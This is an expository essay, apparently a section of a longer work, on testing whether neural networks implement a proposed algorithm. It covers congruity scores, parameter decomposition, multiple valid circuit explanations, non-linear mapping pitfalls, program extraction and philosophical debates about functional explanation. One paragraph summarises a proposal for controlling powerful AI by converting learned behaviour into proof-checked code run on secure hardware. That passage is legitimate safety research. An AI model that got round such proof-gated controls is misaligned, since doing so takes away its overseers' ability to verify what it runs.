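Researchers can check whether a whole network resembles others that follow a known algorithm, rather than testing one site at a time. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test that doesn't require a description of the algorithm. They reason that if two networks use the same algorithm, it should be impossible to tell from their representations which network each variant came from.

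Congruity is a score for comparing the algorithms of two networks, A and B. Researchers first make variants of each network by changing parts that don't contribute to the task. They then check whether A's activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of B, and do the same for B. The distance depends on how well a linear map can turn one network's activity into the other's. If A and B share an algorithm, A's variant and B should each be closer to A about half the time, and congruity is near 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, congruity is 0.

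Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task. Four sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence, and two count to detect duplicates. For each algorithm they generated 100 networks with different architectures and weights, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

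The test detects differences between these networks even though they give nearly the same answers. The intermediate score of 0.43 suggests that congruity can also measure how similar two algorithms are, which is useful in cases like the clock and the pizza, where researchers disagree about whether to count one algorithm or two.

The test also worked on language models that had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but averaged 0.13 between them. Some pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

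To apply this to a tree, we could build reference networks that follow it and others that don't, and see which ones a trained network resembles. This should distinguish the nested and mixed networks. Squaring s gives u² + 2uv + v², and no weighted sum of the nested network's units yields the term uv. High congruity with a nested network would support the tree, but low congruity with all the references might only mean that we hadn't built the right one. Researchers would also need to know which parts of each network matter for the task before they could make variants.

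### Decomposing the weights

All these checks start from a proposed tree or from reference networks. Another approach is to split the weights into parts first and then check whether any of them match the tree.

Some layers have an exact decomposition. A bilinear layer multiplies pairs of weighted sums, so each of its outputs is a quadratic function of its inputs. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) rewrites such an output as

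xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

where Q is a matrix calculated from the weights, the vᵢ are perpendicular directions and the λᵢ say how much each one contributes. The directions with the largest λᵢ give the best short summary of the output.

Even an exact decomposition of this kind can misrepresent the layer's steps. If a bilinear layer multiplies x by y directly, the formula gives ½((x + y)/√2)² − ½((x − y)/√2)². This is the sum-and-difference method, which the layer does not use. The formula also cannot distinguish the nested network from the mixed one. If a bilinear layer receives the four squared inputs and computes u² + v², the two λᵢ are equal, so the directions for s and d fit the formula as well as those for u and v. Q depends only on the layer's input-output function, so it has the same limitation as the tree.

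Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's actual weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach, which looks for the simplest possible parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the computation it requires by building each weight matrix from pieces, each of which responds to one direction of the incoming activity and produces output along one direction. A piece is causally important on an input to the extent that it cannot be removed without changing the output. The method recovered the known mechanisms in several small test networks.

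We can see what this would do with the running example by looking at the layer that combines the four squares. One way to split the nested network's matrix uses two pieces:

- one reads x₁² + x₂² and writes to the unit for u
- the other reads x₃² + x₄² and writes to the unit for v.

The mixed network's matrix also splits into a piece that reads x₁² + x₂² and one that reads x₃² + x₄², but here each piece writes to both s and d. We could equally split either matrix into a piece that reads the sum of all four squares and one that reads the difference between the two pairs' sums.

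The data determine which split the method favors. When x₃ and x₄ are both zero, the split that follows the tree needs only one piece, because the second piece's input is zero and it can be removed, while the split into sum and difference still needs both pieces. If all four inputs are almost always non-zero, every split needs two pieces, so the tree's split has no advantage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) states the underlying assumption that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. That is plausible for language but often false for a physics formula, where every variable usually matters.

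Their version of the method was the first to decompose a full language model, a small one with 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Many pieces had a recognisable role. Some spanned several attention heads, so searching one head at a time would have split them up.

The method's main safeguard is that unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination. Without this requirement, a decomposition could consist of a separate set of weights for every training example, each giving the right output for that example alone. Such a decomposition would reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly without explaining anything about how the model works. To enforce the requirement, Bushnaq and colleagues search during training for the most damaging combination of removals. The finished decomposition withstood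 a short search fairly well, but searches of 160 steps or more found combinations that changed the model's output drastically. The researchers don't know how robust a faithful decomposition needs to be.

Another test is whether repeated runs find the same pieces. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed only the parts of the same model that process two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Two runs with different random seeds agreed closely, especially on the directions the pieces read. In a larger model, they swapped the output directions of selected pieces, and the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", with little effect on other text. The method had not been trained to make such edits possible, so their success is good evidence that these pieces do what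 the decomposition implies. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that if a network performs a task in several redundant ways, the method may find only some of them.

Describing a network's algorithm takes more than a list of its pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues trace how strongly pieces influence one another, but point out that this doesn't give the function that turns earlier quantities into later ones. In the running example, tracing influence could show that the piece reading x₁² + x₂² affects the output without showing that the network squares that sum. To compare the pieces with a tree, we would still have to check what each one carries and how the later layers combine them.

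## If the checks pass, is the mechanism settled?

Passing the checks does not always settle the mechanism, because a network can pass interchange tests for two algorithms that contradict each other. This happens more easily the more freely researchers can choose where to look in the network and how to translate its activations into the algorithm's variables. If the translation is unrestricted, almost any network passes for almost any algorithm. A pass is much better evidence under tight limits, but a network that follows the tree in an unexpected form may then fail.

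### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability rule out all but one explanation. They trained networks small enough to check the candidate explanations one by one. Their first example computes exclusive or (XOR) with two hidden layers of three units each.

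One of the researchers' two searches looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is deleted, and found 85. The researchers then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", whose values match the unit's activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

The other search started from an algorithm and looked for units that could hold its intermediate values. With only two candidate algorithms, it found 159 mappings for which every interchange intervention gave the predicted output, not counting any mapping contained in a larger one. Both algorithms had such mappings, so the tests could not determine which algorithm the network used or which units carried it out.

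Some of these differences matter less than others. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list four formulas that fit. Two of them are:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

These two formulas use the same units and differ only in which activations we call 1 and which 0. If a node quantity is fixed only up to an invertible change of scale, they are the same explanation. The disagreement about location is more serious, because either of two units could serve as "A or B". The other two formulas also need an extra gate in the second hidden layer.

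XOR has only two inputs, so all these explanations use the same tree, a single node joining two leaves. The experiment shows only that the tests can fail to determine how a network computes one node. Showing that a network can pass the tests under two different groupings of its inputs would require an example with more inputs.

### Larger networks and harder tasks

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped the denser circuits to keep the search manageable.

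Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three units per hidden layer on one to six logic gates at once, expecting that learning more gates would leave less spare capacity for alternative explanations. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but did not change significantly beyond that.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these can be combined with the first part of the network, so the whole network has at least as many. They caution that their networks and tasks differ drastically from large language models and that the problem may not carry over, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear at scale has to show why.

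*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives some evidence from language models with about a billion parameters. Yavuz used questions that take two steps, for instance from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked twelve neurons and overwrote their activity with values from the first step alone, which often made the model prefer the first step's answer ("Simba") to the final one ("Scar"). Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. Overwriting all twelve changed the preferred answer on 28 questions across three models, and on 17 of those, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened on 13 of the 15 questions where the model was less sure of its answer and on 4 of the other 13, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between these groups after seeing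 some of the data.

More than one set of neurons may be enough to change an answer, but they don't necessarily implement separate algorithms. The effects of Yavuz's neurons roughly added up, which fits a single mechanism in which many neurons each push the answer a little and any large enough group of them changes it.

### When the map does the computing

The sum-and-difference network for xy shows how the translation itself can produce a pass. After squaring, its units hold p = (x + y)² and q = (x − y)², and its output is (p − q)/4. Swapping x failed at this layer for single units and for directions. Now suppose we allow a map that takes square roots. When x > y > 0,

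x = (√p + √q)/2
y = (√p − √q)/2

The base input (3, 2) gives p = 25 and q = 1, which the map translates into 3 and 2. We replace the 3 with 4 from the source input (4, 1) and translate back, which gives p = (4 + 2)² = 36 and q = (4 − 2)² = 4. The network then returns (36 − 4)/4 = 8, as the tree predicts, so the swap that failed before now succeeds.

The map, not the network, computes x at this layer. The map undoes the network's squaring to recover x, changes it, and squares again. The network never takes a square root, and its next step only subtracts q from p. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) distinguishes interpretation, the labels an observer attaches to a system's states, from implementation, how those states affect later ones. By that standard, p and q are part of the implementation here, and x is a label.

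Most of the other checks do not reveal the problem, because the map's first coordinate equals x exactly. That coordinate stays the same when only y changes, and fixing it doesn't change how the output responds to y. The state after the swap also occurs naturally, since the input (4, 2) gives the same values, 36 and 4.

A wider range of inputs does expose it. If y can be larger than x, the inputs (3, 2) and (2, 3) both give p = 25 and q = 1. Changing x to 4 should give 8 in the first case and 12 in the second, but the network can produce only one output from the same state, so no map, however powerful, can pass both tests.

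### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the trick is general. If we allow any invertible map at each layer, every algorithm for a task passes every interchange test on every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Each layer has a different state for every input, so it loses no information.
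- At each layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The map in the proof gives each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate and stores everything else in the remaining coordinates. After a swap, it has to turn the edited coordinates back into a state of the layer. The third condition guarantees that some state leads to the output the algorithm predicts, and the map sends the edited coordinates to such a state. Building the map requires complete knowledge of the network, and Sutter and colleagues call it an extreme form of overfitting.

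With the same freedom, we can make a network that follows its tree pass as an algorithm that groups the inputs differently. Take the nested network for f = (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², with positive inputs. A roundabout but correct algorithm for f first computes m = x₁ + x₃, then recovers x₁ as m − x₃, and then computes f. Let the base be (1, 1, 1, 1) and the source (1, 1, 3, 1), so that m changes from 2 to 4. The algorithm then recovers x₁ as 3 and predicts (9 + 1)² + (1 + 1)² = 104. In the network, a map that takes square roots can read m from the layer holding the four squares. Setting m to 4 changes the first square from 1 to 9, and the network also returns 10² + 2² = 104. It therefore passes a test for combining x₁ with x₃ first, although it actually combines x₁ with x₂.

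The proof shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them using invertible neural networks. One task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, as in the earlier example about John and Mary. Pythia language models with random weights cannot do this task, but the learned maps still scored 100 per cent on interchange tests with them. Because these models passed despite violating the fifth condition, the ability to choose the right name must have come largely from the map.

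Another of their tasks has a tree with two nodes. Given two pairs of objects, a small perceptron had to detect when the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the score for an algorithm that first compares the objects within each pair dropped sharply in the third layer, which is a clue about where the network combines the comparisons. With non-linear maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave that clue. Even a perceptron with random weights scored over 80 per cent.

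The complexity of the map may still be informative. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to solve the naming task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex maps scored almost perfectly from the start of training, while simpler non-linear maps reached a perfect score only later. Linear maps improved roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to a perfect score only when it was fully trained. Training may put the relevant quantity into a form that later layers can easily use. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this view but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

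Testing a map on new inputs can reveal overfitting. The score was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data. But testing on new inputs is not enough, because the square-root map for p and q works for every input with x > y > 0.

### Restricting the maps

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) builds this kind of restriction into its definition, under which a system implements an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps. The paper connects this choice to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that if any mapping between physical and computational states will do, claims about what a system computes become trivial.

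Their paper gives a circuit that a tree can describe, although the circuit doesn't clearly compute its answer that way. The task is again to compare two pairs. One unit, d₁, records whether the first pair is equal. Another, d₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and is the circuit's output. Nothing uses d₁, but we can define a new variable that is 1 when d₁ and d₂ agree, and this variable records whether the second pair is equal. Described with this variable, the circuit looks as if it compares each pair and then compares the results.

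No linear map can make this translation, so allowing only linear maps would rule out the tree here. Some empirical evidence also supports this restriction. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that a rotation was enough to find the two comparisons in a trained network, and in 2025 they knew of no large pretrained language model that encoded a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks sometimes use non-linear codes.

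Linear maps can also give misleading results. The network described earlier that adds i, j and k has one unit for i + j, another for the whole sum and a third for k, but its output depends only on the second unit. For i + j = 3 and k = 4, the units hold 3, 7 and 4. Suppose we use the first unit as one coordinate and the second minus the first as another. Replacing the first coordinate with 5 while keeping the other at 4 changes the units to 5, 9 and 4. The output is 9, just as it would be if the network added i and j first and then k. This happens because changing the first coordinate also changes the second unit, even though the first unit has no effect on the output. No rotation can produce this result here, because a rotation has to keep its directions perpendicular and cannot stretch them.

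In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found this kind of link in real language models. They proved that an invertible linear map can pass the swap test whenever one direction in a layer separates the inputs clearly enough and another direction changes the output, even if the model never connects the two. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. To demonstrate the problem, they made a subject's gender appear to control whether the model chose "is" or "are", although English verbs do not agree with gender.

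Their other example is a mechanism that researchers had seriously proposed. When a model adds 27 and 64, it may compute a "carry" of 1 from 7 + 4 and add it to the tens. If so, replacing that carry with a 0 from another sum should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1-8B, rotations could not do this consistently, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. The researchers then removed the two dimensions found with this map. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so it seems to hardly need them, though the researchers note that models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

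The geometry also looked wrong for a feature the model uses. In a control task where the model does use the feature, the states for each value already lay in the region that produces the matching output. For the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer.

### Checks with different weaknesses

These results are a reason to use several checks that do not all depend on the same map. In the adding network, deleting the unit for i + j changes no output, which shows that the successful swap was misleading.

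Different results from two checks can also be informative. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting twelve neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held on new questions. But replacing the twelve neurons' activity with their values from other questions changed almost nothing, because their activity was nearly the same every time. The model depended on a roughly constant signal from these neurons, and there was no evidence that they carried information about the particular country or city.

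*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also recommends comparing the result with the same analysis on copies of the network with randomised weights. The title refers to an experiment in which a dead salmon in a brain scanner appeared to respond to photographs of people, because the researchers had not corrected for running many tests. Twenty randomised copies are enough for a test at the usual 5 per cent level. A perfect score with a complex non-linear map would fail this test on the naming task, since random Pythia models also score 100 per cent.

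Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement, that an explanation should account for all of the network's state and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses one formal version, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of low-level variables, the groups don't overlap, and a separate group holds the rest. The mixed network's units, s = u + v and d = u − v, cannot be grouped this way for the running example's u and v, because recovering either u or v takes both units.

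We could also group equivalent descriptions instead of trying to single one out. Sun and Toneva, whose congruity score compares whole networks, treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This would merge explanations that differ only in their labels, such as the two XOR formulas above, but keep explanations distinct if some network can implement one without the other.

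### Does there have to be one right explanation?

A realist about mechanisms holds that a network implements a particular algorithm, which researchers should try to find. This view can still be right when several explanations pass the same tests, since the tests may be too weak to identify the algorithm. But as *Dead Salmons* points out, a realist needs evidence that rules out the alternatives before claiming to have found the algorithm. Preferring the simplest explanation does not always narrow the choice to one. In the XOR experiments, many explanations remained after the researchers selected for simplicity, and two equally simple explanations can be mirror images of each other.

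For a pragmatist, an explanation only needs to help predict and control what the network does, so having several explanations is harmless if each one does that. Méloux and colleagues compare this position to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic interpretability and the pursuit of complete mechanistic understanding as separate research orientations, and list the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem.

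*Dead Salmons* takes the pragmatic side but argues that researchers should state which questions an explanation has to answer, what forms it may take and how they measure its errors. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report them all. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that interpretability papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, including the assumption that the network and the algorithm still match under intervention. Such disclosure matters more when other people rely on the explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts that explanations need not be unique and studies the consequences when a company files one as regulatory evidence. It varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and concludes that evidence from circuits is not robust to these changes.

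### Which tests separate the three networks?

We can apply each reply to the nested, expanded and mixed networks to see how much it helps for a separability tree. The first four rows of the table concern the quantities each network combines in its last step: u and v in the nested network, six fourth-degree terms in the expanded one, and s and d in the mixed one.

| Requirement | Nested | Expanded | Mixed |
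|---|---|---|---|
| One unit holds each node quantity | Yes | No | No |
| A separate group of units holds each node quantity | Yes | Yes | No |
| A separate direction holds each node quantity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some invertible map recovers each node quantity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The branches survive a small change to any non-zero weight | Yes | Yes | No |
| The tree predicts the effect of changing the inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

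Limiting maps to directions therefore rules out the square-root map but does not distinguish these three networks. Requiring single units does distinguish them, but it could also reject a network that follows the tree while spreading each quantity over several units. The choice of layer also matters, because all three networks start by squaring their inputs, and at that layer even the mixed network has a separate group of units for each pair.

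Changing the weights is a useful additional check because it needs no map. As we saw, it detects the mixed network, but it misses the expanded one because that network's terms never mix the two pairs. Comparison with reference networks should detect the expanded network as well, since no weighted sum of the nested network's units equals x₁²x₂².

A pragmatist who only wants to predict the output for new inputs can use the tree equally well for all three networks. One who wants to predict what happens when someone edits or retrains the network also needs to know whether the branches persist when the weights change.

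## What can a tree explain when nobody has looked inside?

A tree can explain a good deal about the function a network computes, and often that is all the user wants to know. For example, a physicist who trains a network on measurements may use it only to estimate the law behind them. If the estimate is accurate, how the network computes it matters little. But the tree is not enough for someone who wants to edit the network, train it further or use it on new kinds of input.

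### From a tree to a law

*KAN 2.0* distinguishes three levels of scientific knowledge: which inputs matter, how they group together, and the exact formula. Physicists usually want the formula, but the paper notes that systems in chemistry and biology are often too complex for an exact formula, and the grouping may be enough.

In the paper's example, the researchers reach the formula qvB/m, the acceleration of a particle with charge q and mass m moving at speed v at right angles to a magnetic field of strength B. The first KAN's tree shows four separate factors, and the researchers build a second KAN that keeps the inputs apart. They then match each of its curves to a simple formula.

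We can check by hand that the exact law passes the test for products. For q and m, for example, f × ∂²f/∂q∂m and ∂f/∂q × ∂f/∂m both equal −qv²B²/m³.

The tree makes the formula much easier to find, because we can look for four curves with one input each instead of a formula with four inputs. Here the curves should be three straight lines and a multiple of 1/m. The tree also lets us predict results we have not measured. If doubling the charge doubles the output at one setting of the other inputs, it must do so at every setting. If each input can take ten values, there are 10,000 combinations, but for a product of four curves, 37 measurements determine them all. We measure one starting combination with a non-zero output, then change each input on its own to its nine other values.

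The second network also tests the tree. If the tree leaves out an interaction between inputs, the second network cannot represent it and should fit the data badly.

Even when the grouping is right, the software can fail to find the formula. *KAN 2.0* also studies a particle moving close to the speed of light in a uniform field. The software recognised the curve for potential energy as a straight line, but it could not identify the curve for kinetic energy, which is 1/√(1 − v²) − 1 in suitable units. It searches only for simple functions, and this one has a square inside another function. The researchers had to assume the square and fit the rest with another KAN.

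Networks can even compute different functions and all be right about the physics. *KAN 2.0* trained KANs to find quantities that stay constant while an object oscillates in two dimensions. The object has position (x, y) and momentum (pₓ, p_y). Three random seeds led to three different answers:

- ½(x² + pₓ²), the energy of the motion along x
- ½(y² + p_y²), the energy of the motion along y
- xp_y − ypₓ, the angular momentum.

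These functions have different trees. The first has leaves only for x and pₓ, while the last pairs x with p_y and y with pₓ. A physicist can learn something true about the oscillator from each.

### Replacing the network with a program

Once we have tested a formula, we can use it in place of the network, and the network's mechanism then no longer affects any result.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed doing this with powerful AI systems. They argue that neural networks are better than ordinary software at learning because gradients show how to improve the weights, whereas a search through all possible programs has no such guide. Once a network has learned an algorithm, they argue, ordinary software could run it just as efficiently. They therefore suggest that one AI system learn a task and another, with full access to the first one's weights, turn what it learned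 into code. People would run the code only with a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification, and secure hardware would block any code without such a proof.

For this purpose, the code can use a different method from the network's. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a benchmark in which researchers start from a trained network and recover the algorithm behind its training data "or an equivalent one". For a list-sorting task, a proof that the new program sorts correctly is valid even if the network sorts them differently.

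However, the proof covers only the program, so anyone who keeps using the network cannot rely on it. Suppose we recover the running example, f = (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², from the network described earlier that adds a ripple of 0.001 × sin(1000(x₁ + x₃)) to f. We can prove that the formula never gives a negative number, but the network returns about −0.0008 when x₁ is −0.001 and the other inputs are zero.

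Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues (2024) soon tried to automate the extraction. Their system MIPS, described in *Opening the AI black box*, turns recurrent networks into Python programs. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. In a network that added binary numbers, the hidden states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. MIPS labels such clusters with bits or whole numbers, tabulates the next state for each state and input, and looks for a simple formula that fits the table. For some tables it uses the formula search from AI Feynman.

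MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of the 62 from examples but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. The benchmark included only tasks that the recurrent networks had learned perfectly, so it measured extraction and not learning.

Unlike the tree converter, MIPS uses the network's internals, although it aims only to produce a program with the same behaviour. Its programs are therefore some evidence about what a network remembers between steps. They are weaker evidence about how the network updates its memory, because MIPS replaces each update with a simple formula that gives the same results. It also tries every way of assigning bits to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

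Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extended this kind of work to small transformers. They first translate the transformer into a program. The translation is exact if the layers that rescale activations can be replaced by linear ones, but the program is enormous. They then delete parts that have little effect on the predictions and replace others with simple operations. This often produced short, readable programs for models that also worked on inputs longer than their training inputs. One such program found the majority symbol by counting how often each symbol appeared. The method did not succeed on models that failed on longer inputs.

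Huang and colleagues accept a program if it matches the model on at least 90 per cent of inputs. That may be good enough for a hypothesis about how the model works. But a program that replaced the model could give a different answer on up to one input in ten, so it would need its own proof or tests.

Another approach is to design networks so that programs are easier to extract. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a transformer that training pushes towards discrete choices. The method performed about as well as MIPS on the tasks both were tested on, and it also handled tasks whose intermediate values are continuous. All three projects use algorithmic tasks, which have short programs to find, so they give little evidence that an extracted program could replace a large language model.

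### Edits, further training and new inputs

If we keep the network, the tree leaves several practical questions unanswered. The nested, expanded and mixed networks for the running example all have the same tree and return 106 for the input (1, 2, 0, 3), but they respond very differently to changes.

| | Nested | Expanded | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit we delete | u | x₁²x₂² | s |
| Output for (1, 2, 0, 3) after the deletion | 81 | 98 | 8 |
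| Change in the output for (0, 3, 1, 2) after retraining on (1, 2, 0, 3) | +0.56 | +0.38 | +1.00 |

Each deletion set one unit to zero. The tree could not have predicted the effects, because it doesn't show which units exist. If internal checks have found a unit that carries u, we can use the tree to predict what happens when we change that unit, but we need those checks to know which unit it is.

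For the last row, suppose we use gradient descent to adjust only the last layer's weights until the output for (1, 2, 0, 3) is 107. All three networks originally return 106 for both this input and (0, 3, 1, 2). Retraining also changes the second output, by a different amount in each network. In the mixed network it rises by exactly 1, because the last layer receives the same values, s² = 196 and d² = 16, for both inputs. Retraining also adds a small term proportional to uv to the mixed network's function, which is then no longer a sum of one part for x₁ and x₂ and another for x₃ and x₄. The functions of the other two networks still have that form.

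Networks can also differ in how fast they learn. In experiments by Clune and colleagues, the more modular networks adapted to a new task much faster.

A tree also tells us little about inputs outside the range in which we tested it. We have seen that a function can have a different tree there, and even if the tree stays the same, the outputs can be wrong. The relativistic mass of an object is m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), and at low speeds m₀(1 + v²/2c²) is almost the same. *KAN 2.0* mentions this approximation to explain why one of its networks settled on a less accurate solution. At a tenth of the speed of light, the two formulas differ by less than one part in 20,000. At nine tenths, they give 2.29m₀ and 1.41m₀. Both formulas have the same tree, with a leaf for m₀ and a node that joins v and c, so a network trained on slow objects could have the right tree and still give a mass almost 40 per cent too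 low at nine tenths of the speed of light.

### Does breaking down a task explain how a system does it?

Psychologists often break a mental skill into steps without knowing which parts of the brain carry them out. Philosophers disagree about whether this explains the skill, and their arguments also apply to trees.

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) defends this kind of explanation, which breaks a complex capacity down into simpler ones, organised as in a program or flow chart. On an assembly line, the simpler capacities belong to separate workers and machines, but when a cook follows a recipe, stirring and pouring are capacities of the whole cook. Cummins later gave an arithmetical example in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*. His capacity to multiply 27 by 32 breaks down into capacities to multiply 2 by 7, add 5 and 1, and so on, but as far as anyone knows, no part of him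 has these capacities.

In the running example, any network that computes f returns u² when we set x₃ and x₄ to zero, and u² is a rescaled version of the node quantity u. The network as a whole can therefore compute the node quantity, even if none of its units does. This is true of both the mixed network and the nested one.

Cummins finds such explanations more interesting when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original one and different in kind, and when their organisation is more complex. By this standard, the tree for the eight-input function in *KAN 2.0* does fairly well, since it breaks the function into seven nodes with two inputs each. A tree with all its leaves on one node breaks nothing down. Even a detailed tree shows only how the nodes are connected until we find a formula for each one.

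But an analysis of a capacity may describe only one of several ways to exercise it. For example, we can also compute f by finding s and d, squaring both and halving the total. Cummins agrees, and writes that the analysis must eventually reach capacities we can explain by studying the system itself. Otherwise, he says, we have no reason to think we have found how this system does the task. So even on his view, a tree alone does not support a mechanistic claim about a particular network.

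A machine's side effects, such as how long it takes to answer, are sometimes a clue to its method. Cummins imagines two machines that multiply, one by the method taught in school and the other by repeated addition. The second takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12. This timing does not prove that a machine uses repeated addition, because another machine could calculate how long repeated addition would take and delay its answers to match.

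An ordinary feedforward network performs the same operations for every input, so we are unlikely to learn much about its mechanism from its timing, but we might learn something from its rounding errors. Suppose two networks multiply 1,000 by 0.0001, keeping only seven significant digits. The one that multiplies directly returns 0.1, but the one that uses the sum-and-difference method returns 0.05 because it rounds the sum to 1,000 before squaring. The tree converter's thresholds could easily hide this difference.

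Cummins also separates explanation from prediction. Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of certain lines in the spectrum of hydrogen but does not explain why the lines are there. People predicted tides from tables long before Newton explained them. *KAN 2.0* places formulas at the causal end of its scale of scientific explanations, but by Cummins's argument a formula fitted to data may only describe what happens. Similarly, we can learn from a tree read as a list of regularities that a network gives the same output when we swap x₁ and x₂, and still ask what inside the network makes this so.

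The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a functional analysis, which breaks a capacity into simpler ones, is an incomplete explanation of a mechanism. *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a post announcing their paper, calls such analyses "elliptical mechanistic explanations", which leave out some of the system's structure and become full explanations once someone fills it in. Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, divides this position into three claims: functional and mechanistic explanations do not differ in kind, functional analysis is a form of mechanistic explanation, and a functional analysis is unsatisfactory as it stands.

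On this view, the tree for the running example is a sketch that leaves out where the network holds u and v and which connections combine them. We can fill in these details for the nested network by pointing to two units. But no unit in the mixed network holds either quantity, so if we require single units, the tree is a mistaken sketch of that network rather than an incomplete one. We can't tell from the tree alone whether it is incomplete or mistaken.

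A commenter on the post objected that breaking down a task can explain its subtasks, their order and the result without any knowledge of the parts. In *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, Rumana (2025) defends Piccinini and Craver's argument for some explanations, but also concedes that an explanation of a general pattern of behaviour can leave out the parts, because systems with different parts can share a stable pattern. An explanation of why one individual behaved as it did should include them.

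Rumana makes another exception for questions about why one thing happened rather than another. In a memory experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg, people saw a list of numbers and then said whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long whether or not it had been, which suggests that they checked the whole list every time. Checking the whole list explains why they didn't answer faster when the number was on it, and this explanation doesn't mention any part of the brain.

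These distinctions apply to separability trees. Every network that computes f gives the same output for (1, 2, 0, 3) and (2, 1, 0, 3) because x₁ and x₂ affect f only through u, which is 5 in both cases. The same fact explains why a particular network's output stayed at 106 when we swapped the first two inputs. But it doesn't explain how that network arrived at 106. The nested network computes 5² + 9² and the mixed one computes (14² + (−4)²)/2, so we have to look inside to find out which calculation was used.
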